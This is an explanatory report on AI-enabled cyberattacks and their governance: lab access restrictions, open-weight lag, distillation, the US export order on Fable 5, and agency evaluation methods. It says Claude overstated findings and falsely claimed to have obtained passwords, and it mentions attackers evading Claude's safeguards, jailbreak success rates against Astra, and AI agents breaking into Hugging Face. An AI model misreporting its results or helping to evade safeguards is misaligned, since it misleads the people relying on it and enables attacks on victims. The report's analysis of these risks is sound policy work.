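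Security researchers outside Anthropic doubted the figure. The company had published almost none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other defenders would need to check its account against their own records. Skeptics also noted that hackers have automated parts of their work for decades, and some wondered how the attackers got such reliable results from a model that often failed at ordinary users' tasks.

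The complaint about missing traces is strong, because without them Anthropic is the only source for what happened on its own service. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, since it sells its models to defenders, but it had to admit that a foreign intelligence operation had used its product and evaded its safeguards. The doubt about dependability is consistent with Anthropic's own report, which says that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

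Even if the percentage is accurate, it doesn't show how difficult the automated work was, and people may have done the hardest parts. They chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude. The campaign is reasonable evidence that a capable state group found agents worth using in 2025, but it reveals little about how much the agents added to the group's existing capabilities. UK AISI's later results make heavy automation more plausible, but they come from newer models and can't confirm what happened in 2025.

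More recent reports give less detail. Booz Allen, which sells cyber services to the US government, mentions that suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Engadget attributes an outage at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to an "AI-powered hack" but doesn't say what the AI did. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and judged 80 of them nationally significant, but one can't tell from such totals which attacks would have failed without AI.

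### Why two companies restricted their models

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it wouldn't release the model generally. The system card gives the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason. *Overview*, a summary of the system card, says that cyber skills drove the decision and that Anthropic's scaling policy didn't require withholding the model. In a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6, which was two months older. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, says the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, some in major operating systems.

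Anyone with unrestricted access to the model could presumably have found such flaws too, before the software's makers had fixed them. Anthropic therefore gave the model to Project Glasswing, its name for a group of organizations that could fix widely used software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* names Amazon Web Services as one member. The arrangement gave defenders a short head start. In June, Anthropic gave the successor, Claude Mythos 5, to selected partners and sold Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not claim these safeguards were perfect.

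OpenAI took a different route with GPT-6 Astra. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its danger thresholds, rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets them out:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
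- The model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI said on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached the level, the first of its models to do so.

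Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser's defenses and took full control of a well-protected operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

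This is impressive, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so the published evidence for the first condition is incomplete. Zero Energy is better evidence for the second condition, although the setup error weakens it somewhat. Constantin reports that UK AISI thinks its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. The rating looks reasonable as a precaution, although Irregular's results show that the model still fails against many difficult targets.

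OpenAI released Astra two days after the rating. The public version refuses advanced cyber work, and only a small group of testers had access to its full abilities at first. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once, so refusals alone wouldn't stop a patient attacker. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI also runs classifiers, looks for patterns across conversations and applies tighter limits to suspicious accounts.

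Anthropic and OpenAI both kept the strongest cyber abilities for approved users and sold the public a restricted version. Their decisions differed mostly in timing. Anthropic waited for its next model before selling a restricted version to the public, and OpenAI delayed Astra for some weeks to strengthen the safeguards.

### Does AI favor attackers or defenders?

Attackers and defenders can both use AI models to find software flaws. Whether AI makes countries safer or less safe therefore depends on who finds the flaws first and how long fixes take to reach everyone who uses the software.

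Defenders have some advantages over attackers. A software maker has the full source code and can run a model on it to look for flaws before selling the product. It doesn't have to hide what it is doing, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, also suggests using AI to harden systems, detect and investigate intrusions, and automate the response.

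The usual reply is that a defender has to fix every flaw because an attacker needs only one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each of them. The attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If the maker fixes 90 of them first, the attacker's chance of finding at least one of the other ten is still 65%.

But the calculation assumes that the attacker's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether the maker found it. If both use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws. The 90 that the maker fixed would include most of those the attacker would have found, and the remaining ten would be ones that such models miss. So when both sides have similar tools, whoever uses them first has the advantage, which is a good argument for giving defenders early access.

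The head start may not last long. According to Help Net Security, Haigh cited UK AISI reporting that open-weight models lag the best ones by four to six months, and he expected open models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027. RUSI, a British defense think tank, also expected these abilities to spread and noted that China's 360 Digital Security Group had reported progress on its own system for finding flaws.

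Once defenders find a flaw, the software's maker still has to write and test a patch, and then each user has to install it. The patch can also reveal the flaw, because an attacker can compare the new version of the program with the old one.

Suppose attackers need ten days to build an attack from a newly released patch. A bank that installs patches within five days is safe, and a small water company that takes 60 days is exposed for 50. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the bank is exposed for four days and the water company for 59. The bank can become safe again by patching within hours, as the NCSC now recommends. The water company's exposure has grown by less than a fifth. Its bigger problem is that an AI agent costing $168 to run may make the company worth attacking for the first time.

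Small operators are also the least able to patch faster. ITPro reports that the energy sector still relies on old systems that were not designed to connect to the internet, and that these can be difficult to patch or unable to run modern protections. An engineer can't casually restart the machine that controls a pumping station. If AI finds far more flaws, these operators will have far more patches to install. OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026) summarizes an NCSC warning about such a "patch wave".

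Patches also don't stop intrusions that start with a stolen password or a convincing email. Passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret that stays on the user's device, help against many of these. Haigh acknowledged that none of the NCSC's advice was new. Many organizations have had years to follow it and haven't, so most of them probably won't hurry to do so now.

RUSI raises the possibility that, if attackers and defenders have comparable AI tools, the advantage will shift to work that people still do better than AI, such as applying niche technical skills, operating against physical equipment, or recruiting an insider. All of these suit a well-funded intelligence service better than a criminal gang. AI could then reduce the number of easy intrusions at well-run companies without doing much to keep out a determined state.

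For the next year or two, attackers probably gain more than defenders overall, because they can use a new model as soon as they get it and most defenders can't. The balance will vary greatly between targets. A browser maker with a large security team may well end up safer than it was before AI, since it can run the best models on its own code and send fixes to most users automatically. In its assessment of the threat to 2027, the NCSC judged that there would almost certainly be a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't. Hospitals, councils and small utilities are likely to take longest to catch up, and intrusions on them are also the most likely to interrupt essential services.

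## Why these risks are treated as transnational

According to Anthropic, the hackers behind the GTG-1002 campaign worked for the Chinese state. They used an American company's model to target about 30 organizations around the world. A government trying to protect its own ministries from such a campaign would have needed some influence over people, software or companies abroad. This is the basic reason for treating augmented risks as transnational. The label fits some of these risks much better than others, and calling a risk transnational doesn't establish how many governments have to cooperate.

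### Transnational, international and global

A transnational risk has causes, means or effects that cross borders, so no state can remove it alone. "International" usually describes dealings between governments, such as wars and treaties. A global risk could do serious harm in most of the world.

A gang that locks a foreign hospital's files is a transnational problem, though there may be no government behind it and most of the world won't be affected. A border war between two countries is an international problem, but it may do little harm elsewhere. An engineered virus as contagious as influenza would be a global problem even if someone made it in their own country with a domestic company's model.

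Calling a risk "transnational" or "global" affects what people expect governments to do. Two police forces may be able to deal with a gang that lives in one country and steals in another, while a pandemic involves nearly every health ministry in the world. Calling every transnational risk "global" suggests that only a worldwide agreement would help, which is often untrue.

### The argument

The case for treating augmented risks as transnational has four premises:

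1. Attackers, their tools and their victims are often in different countries.
2. AI capabilities spread across borders through online services, open weights, theft and copying.
3. Countries share weaknesses, because they run the same software and pathogens travel.
4. One state's controls therefore leave it exposed to what happens elsewhere.

The fourth premise does not automatically follow from the other three, though it is supposed to. If every dangerous model ran on computers in a single country, that country's controls could protect everyone, even if attackers and victims were spread across many countries.

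### Attackers, tools and victims

Cyber attacks are a good example of a transnational risk. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. DeepSeek is Chinese, but anyone can download its models, so using one doesn't reveal where the hackers were. An investigator might need server records from one country, a suspect from another and evidence from victims in a dozen more, and any of those governments could refuse to help.

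Biological and chemical attacks fit the transnational description less well. Aum Shinrikyo made its sarin in Japan and released it in Tokyo. A similar group today would probably also attack in its own country, since carrying a dangerous substance through customs increases the risk of arrest. The AI model might be the only foreign part of the plot. The country would then depend on a foreign developer to notice suspicious questions, but its own police could do most of the other work of stopping the attack.

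### How fast capabilities cross borders

A developer can offer a model online in most of the world on the day of release. Developers block some countries, but users can get around the blocks, as Anthropic found when scientists evaded its regional restrictions. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the whole model without the developer's monitoring. If the developer publishes the weights itself, anyone can use the model without that monitoring.

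The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is a rough measure of how long defenders have before a new capability spreads beyond its developer's control. Two useful sources are Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects the group's research on the subject, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The Decoder reports another estimate, from Lyptus Research.

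| Source | What it measured | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model in October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| AISI | Cyber | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Offensive cyber tasks | Up to early 2026 | About 5.7 months |

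UK AISI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight model and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On simulated networks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

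The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 illustrates Epoch AI's general figure. It scored 151.6 on Epoch's capabilities index in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. The best closed model in April, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.4, but its uncertainty range overlaps with Kimi K2.6's, so the lag for any single model is less reliable than the average.

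A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks closed models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models can. Progress at the frontier can also be uneven, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 was released openly in August, and Epoch's estimate of the lag would place it at the frontier level of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

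Government testers at CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models at cyber work, though it was probably the most capable open-weight model in that area at its release. According to The Decoder, CAISI and UK AISI then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The tests included 41 flaws in the software that Chrome uses to run web pages' code. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop attacks.

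Open-weight models are also cheap to use. AISI estimates that a long attempt at one of its networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the cost of one with Opus. Attackers also won't always need a data center to match the performance of today's frontier models. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards catch up with the frontier's performance within a year.

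Capabilities spread quickly, but a lead of several months is long enough to find and repair many flaws. That lead is much less useful to a water company that takes years to replace its equipment.

The lag could also grow if developers publish less. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest version of its Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models. These decisions followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. According to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026), the draft dates from October 16, covers 40 technologies and is not yet in force.

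DeepSeek has since adopted a policy that goes further. A Bulgarian news article, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, reports that the company may stop publishing the weights of models at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous field, unless an internal analysis documents a margin of safety. The article also cites SemiAnalysis, which counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety test results for only 3.6%, or about 31. Given that record, the policy offers little assurance until outsiders can see DeepSeek apply it.

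### Copying by distillation

A company can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights by using its answers to train another model. In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

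The agencies describe a gray market of "transfer stations", proxy services that let users in China reach American models despite regional blocks. The companies also spread their requests across cloud providers and resellers, switched routes automatically when one failed, and shared premium subscriptions between teams. Fox News reports that Anthropic had earlier accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like those of ordinary heavy users.

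The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that American companies watch for such patterns, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Altering answers seems risky because a wrongly suspected customer could get worse answers without knowing it.

Distillation is an ordinary technique. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that it is "not inherently nefarious", since companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones and academics distill other people's models for research. Chinese companies are also not the only ones that copy competitors. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company, xAI. The agencies object to the scale of the Chinese companies' distillation, their evasion of restrictions and their breach of the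 American companies' terms.

The dates in the agencies' published account can't all be right. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied from American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the American models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations earlier in the year, according to TechRadar.

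The agencies also think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying. Awareness is much weaker than direction, so it wouldn't make the companies state actors.

Whether distillation is a security risk or mainly a commercial grievance depends on what the companies copied and what they did with it. For DeepSeek, the agencies list abilities including legal work, writing and agentic functions, but not hacking or weapons work. Moonshot's list includes software engineering, which is closer to hacking. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and that foreign governments could use these models for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, but the tests of Kimi K3 support its claim about safeguards.

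The same tests suggest that copying has limits. The agencies claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, but Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models at developing attacks. This may be because Fable's safeguards block the most advanced cyber answers, so other developers can't collect them as training data. If so, safeguards on an American model also somewhat limit what attackers can do with a Chinese copy.

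### Shared weaknesses

People in every country use the same few browsers, operating systems and cloud services. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in their code but had not yet shipped them to users. Each attack required only one click from the victim. An attacker who pays for such an attack can use it in any country where people run that version of Firefox.

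Contagious diseases cross borders even more easily. Covid-19 reached most countries within about three months of the first reports from Wuhan, despite travel bans. A country with perfect control over its own laboratories would still be exposed to an outbreak that began in another country's laboratory.

Other risks are more local. Sarin disperses and a radiological weapon contaminates a district, so people in other countries are mostly safe, though those countries may suffer politically. Industrial plants often run old or customized equipment, so an attack that works on one pumping station may need a lot of adjustment to work on another. Countries that share a flaw may also differ greatly in how quickly they repair it.

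A single repair to shared software can also protect users in many countries. When Firefox's developers ship a fix for a flaw, they protect users in Kenya and Norway at the same time, without any negotiation between governments. For these flaws, helping a small number of software makers may do more good than getting every state to pass the same law. A new virus has no equivalent fix, since countries have to buy vaccines, distribute them and persuade people to take them.

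### How exposed one state's controls leave it

The claim that a state can't protect itself alone is often explained as a weakest-link problem. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated the idea in 1983 with an island where each resident builds part of the sea defenses, and the lowest part determines whether everyone gets flooded.

In a hypothetical example, ten jurisdictions each have one dangerous model and an independent 95% chance of containing it for a year. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If one government makes its own containment perfect, that chance rises only to 0.95⁹, or about 63%. Even if that government spent heavily to do this, it would still face a 37% chance that a dangerous model escapes somewhere else.

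The calculation assumes that failures are independent, that the ten jurisdictions are equally careful, and that a single escape exposes all of them equally. It also leaves out any defenses a country has against an escaped model. The result depends heavily on some of these assumptions and on the number of jurisdictions.

| Invented case | Chance that every model stays contained |
|---|---|
| Ten jurisdictions, 95% each | 60% |
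| The same, with one made perfect | 63% |
| All ten improve to 99% | 90% |
| Nine at 95% and one at 50% | 32% |
| Only two jurisdictions, 95% each | 90% |
| The same two, with one made perfect | 95% |

These figures support cooperation when many jurisdictions have dangerous models. Improving containment modestly everywhere helps far more than perfecting it in one place. Helping the careless jurisdiction is also effective, since making its containment perfect would raise the overall chance of containment from 32% to 63%. But if only two jurisdictions have such models, one of them can halve the risk by itself.

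The assumption that the jurisdictions fail independently is also doubtful. If all ten relied on the same safeguard, a single trick that defeated it would tend to make them fail together. In the extreme case where they always fail together, the chance that all ten succeed is 95%, not 60%.

The most important omission is domestic defense. In the original example, the chance that at least one model escapes is 40%. If a country's defenses have a 50% chance of preventing serious harm when that happens, its risk falls to 20%. Perfect containment of its own model would have reduced the risk only to 37%. A state that can't control other countries' models can therefore still substantially reduce its own risk by patching networks and preparing hospitals.

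Existing controls often don't cover all of a state's own models. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but reportedly doesn't yet cover open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on these models work only at the right chokepoints. Once people abroad have downloaded a model's weights, a government can't order them all to delete their copies the way it can order a company to switch off an online service.

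Open weights create exposure, but they can also help defenders. When agents from OpenAI, an American company, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off many more. Papadatos told The Next Web that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos seems right about hospitals, but Hugging Face's experience suggests that technically skilled defenders do benefit.

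### Four reasons for common rules

Some responses to a transnational risk work well enough at the national level. International cooperation takes time and diplomatic effort, so governments have to choose where to cooperate. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from an Oxford University research program, lists four factors that give states a reason to govern AI together. All four apply to augmented risks, to different degrees.

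**Cross-border externalities** are harms to people in other countries. If 95% of the potential victims of an open-weight model live abroad, its home government has little selfish reason to consider the harm to them when deciding whether to allow the release. These externalities are probably the strongest reason for international cooperation on contagious weapons and widely used software.

**Regulatory arbitrage** means moving an activity to wherever the rules are weakest. A developer that can't publish a model in one country might publish it from another, and transfer stations let users do something similar. The worry is greater for users, who can change services in minutes, than for large developers, which can't easily move data centers, staff and investors.

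**Governance capacity is uneven** across countries. Very few governments have the staff and computing power to test a frontier model, and the others have to rely on foreign test results or do without. This gives richer countries a selfish reason to help poorer ones, at least where a failure in one country can harm the rest.

**Interoperability** means that different countries' rules and systems work together. If two testing bodies use the same tasks but give models different budgets, the same model may look dangerous in one report and harmless in the other. A shared definition of an incident would help a government recognize that an attack on its power company resembles one reported abroad a week earlier.

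Dennis and colleagues applied the four factors to nine policy areas. They found strong benefits from internationalizing model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols, oversight of companies that rent out computing power, and tracing where content came from. The benefits were lower or mixed for chip distribution, data privacy, data provenance and bias reduction. These findings support a fairly modest set of common measures, most of which involve sharing information, but not the idea that every AI rule has to be international because some AI risks are.

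### Objections

The first objection is that a few governments could deal with much of the problem, because frontier development is concentrated in a few countries. Nearly all the recent models in Epoch AI's data come from American or Chinese companies. If the American and Chinese governments both kept their countries' most dangerous models under control, the rest of the world would face much less risk, whatever rules it adopted. In the illustrative calculation, this would reduce the number of jurisdictions from ten to two.

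The concentration of frontier AI development in the United States and China is a good argument against a worldwide treaty on how companies develop these models, but the risks are still transnational. Criminals in many countries use models from both, and their victims live all over the world. The concentration may also be temporary, since the cost of training a model as capable as last year's best tends to fall. For now, containment seems to be mainly a problem for the United States and China, but every country needs defenses.

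Another objection is that states are also attackers. A government that wants AI for its own spying has little reason to accept limits on it, and its promises would be hard to check. China's draft rule would restrict what foreigners can obtain but would not limit Chinese agencies. Charles Li, an analyst at the cyber research organization TeamT5, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly regards these capabilities as strategic assets. Washington presumably sees its own AI capabilities similarly, since the NSA's job includes breaking into foreign networks.

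Rival governments can have a common interest in keeping some abilities away from terrorists and criminals. Neither the United States nor China would gain if a terrorist group released a virus that infected both populations, and both have problems with criminals who lock hospital files. They are much less likely to agree on espionage, where one government gains at the other's expense. Transnational risks therefore give governments a reason to want cooperation, but don't make it likely.

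Most of the work of defending against these risks has to happen nationally or locally. A ministry decides how quickly to patch its computers, a city maintains its water system, and a hospital keeps its own backups. None of this requires foreign consent, and governments that spend years on international declarations can neglect it. But the ministry's patch usually comes from a foreign company, and the warning that it is urgent may come from a foreign agency.

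No state can remove these risks alone, but most states can substantially reduce their own exposure, and the two leading states can reduce everyone's. The argument for treating the risks as transnational therefore holds, but in a weaker form than it is sometimes given.

### The Fable 5 order

In June 2026 the United States tried to deal with a transnational risk alone by cutting foreign nationals off from two American models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order, which the company received on June 12, applied to every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

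Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around the models' safeguards, although the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company considered the weaknesses minor and common to other AI models, and spoke of a "misunderstanding". It had an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders had little way to check because the government didn't publish its reasons.

Khawam explains that the order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* adds that Amazon's cloud business received a request to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

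The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic used an existing legal power in a new way. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* inferred that the department had relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, its main authority over dual-use exports. The act lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a license for activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such "is-informed" letters about sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms that Anthropic's order was an is-informed letter, and that it required a license before any export or transfer of the models to a foreign person.

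The order's target was new. An export usually means sending something abroad, but a Fable user sends questions to Anthropic's computers and gets answers back, and the model's weights never move. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control law, which raised questions about whether the government can dictate who may use an AI system. The order ended before those questions were clearly answered.

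The export controls lasted 18 days, ending on June 30 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Before that, the Commerce Department had authorized Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). His statement is too vague to show what had changed or whether the original danger had been serious.

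The order is evidence against the claim that one state's controls can never protect it. The United States removed two of the world's most capable models from every country within hours by sending one letter. It could do this because Anthropic is an American company and had not shared the weights.

The order was powerful but poorly targeted, because nationality is a bad guide to intent. It covered a foreign cancer researcher in Boston, but would have let an American ransomware gang keep its access if Anthropic had been able to tell users apart by nationality. Anthropic's other models and those of other companies also stayed available, and Z.AI released GLM-5.2 that same month. An attacker who lost Fable could have moved to a somewhat weaker model that no government could switch off.

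The cutoff didn't stop copying for long either. If the agencies' advisory is right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable data, Moonshot probably collected that data in the few days before the order or in the weeks after the order ended.

Allies got no general exemption, so a British hospital's security team needed a license just as a Chinese intelligence officer did. Allied countries run much of the same software as the United States, so a flaw that their defenders didn't find during those weeks could have left American networks exposed too. No public evidence shows that the order prevented an attack or that the loss of access allowed one, but 18 days may have been too short for either effect to appear.

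The longer-term effect on allies may matter more. A foreign ministry that builds its defenses around an American model now knows that it can lose access without warning. According to AISI, one benefit of open-weight models is that their providers can't change or withdraw them once they are in use. Governments that want that assurance have a stronger reason to choose open-weight models, many of them Chinese, so orders like this one could increase demand for the models that Washington is least able to control.

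## How agencies test models and judge the threat

The Fable 5 order rested on a judgment about what a model could add to an attack. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reports that a threat intelligence report from Amazon convinced the Trump administration to issue the order. It also reports that older Claude models and open-weight Chinese models could already do what Amazon had described. If those models could, Amazon's findings were a weak reason to single out Fable, though they may still be evidence about AI in general.

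Before officials act on a model, they need both a capability evaluation and a threat assessment. The evaluation tests what the model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed. The assessment judges who could attack, with what intent and capability, and how likely an attack is. A model can do very well in the evaluation but barely change the threat assessment, for example if nobody who wants to misuse it can get access.

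### From a threat to a set of tasks

An evaluation starts with a threat scenario, such as a criminal gang that wants to break into hospital networks through staff web browsers. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends a catalog of the techniques attackers could use AI for, drawn from real attacks and from what research suggests is possible. Existing catalogs at the time mostly covered attacks on AI models themselves. The paper also suggests restricting access to the new catalog, since it could give attackers ideas. However, testers who start from known techniques may not look for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

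Testers then break the scenario into tasks they can score. The gang would have to find a flaw in the browser, turn it into a working attack, and get from the browser to the rest of the hospital's network. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University researchers, tests the second task. It gives a model a flawed version of the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. The model earns credit for up to 16 achievements, from crashing the program to running code of its choice. Because the model receives the flaw at the start, a high score doesn't show that it can find one on its own.

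### Getting the model's best performance

Testers want to know what a determined attacker could get out of a model, so they try to remove obstacles that such an attacker might get around. For closed models, this takes the developer's cooperation. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that Chinese open-weight model with versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had their system-level safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off. The refusals developers had trained into the models stayed in place. CAISI didn't test any version of GLM-5.2 retrained not to refuse, although an attacker could make one.

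CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. Setup mistakes can make a capable model look weak, so CAISI checked its setup by reproducing two of the benchmark scores that Z.ai had published.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance with good instructions, tools and enough computing time. Small choices can matter a lot. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer but contained no mathematics.

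An agent also needs a budget. CAISI measures its budgets in weighted tokens, which count the text a model writes more heavily than the text it reads:

Weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 tokens of distinct material, but rereads its growing history so often that its total input reaches 20 million tokens. Its weighted total is 200,000 + 92,000 + 400,000 = 692,000 tokens, which is within the 1 million that CAISI allowed for each of its harder hacking challenges. A fixed budget makes the comparison between models fairer, but an attacker willing to pay for ten times as many tokens might succeed where the test recorded a failure.

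These choices also make it risky to compare scores from different testers. CAISI notes that its scores on one popular programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because their prompts, agent software and budgets differ.

### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Knowledge and reasoning on many topics, at low cost | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
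| Agent tasks | Whether a model can finish a technical job alone | Whether it can combine jobs into an attack |
| Simulated environments | Whether a model can link many steps | Alert defenders and the mess of real systems |
| Human trials | Whether a model helps people do better than a control group | Newer models, and anything too dangerous to rehearse |

DualChem is a question set, and UK AISI's cyber ranges are simulated environments. Of the four kinds of test, only human trials measure uplift directly, but they are also the slowest. New models came out before the eight-week laboratory trial with novices had finished. Agencies can sensibly use cheap tests to choose which models to put through expensive ones.

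Two tests of the same general skill can rank models differently. In CAISI's results, Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available credit on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, compared with 66% for Mythos Preview. An agency that had used only one of these tests might have misjudged which model was better at hacking.

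### Turning scores into a comparison

CAISI combines its benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the models are the students. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability:

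p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((δ − θ)/400))

In a May 2026 evaluation, CAISI (2026) scored the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The formula gives DeepSeek's model a 50% chance of success on a task of difficulty 800, and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

CAISI also measures how many months a model lags by finding when American models reached the same level. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own published results suggested about two. The difference came mostly from the choice of tests, since CAISI included several that DeepSeek hadn't reported, two of which weren't public. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which guards well against picking tests to suit a conclusion but doesn't prove they were the right ones.

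A single scale also hides the kind of difference seen between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because the method assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model. CAISI therefore fits a separate scale for cyber skills. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December 2025 overall, but on cyber tasks it matched one from February 2026, and this shorter gap is the relevant one for a security agency.

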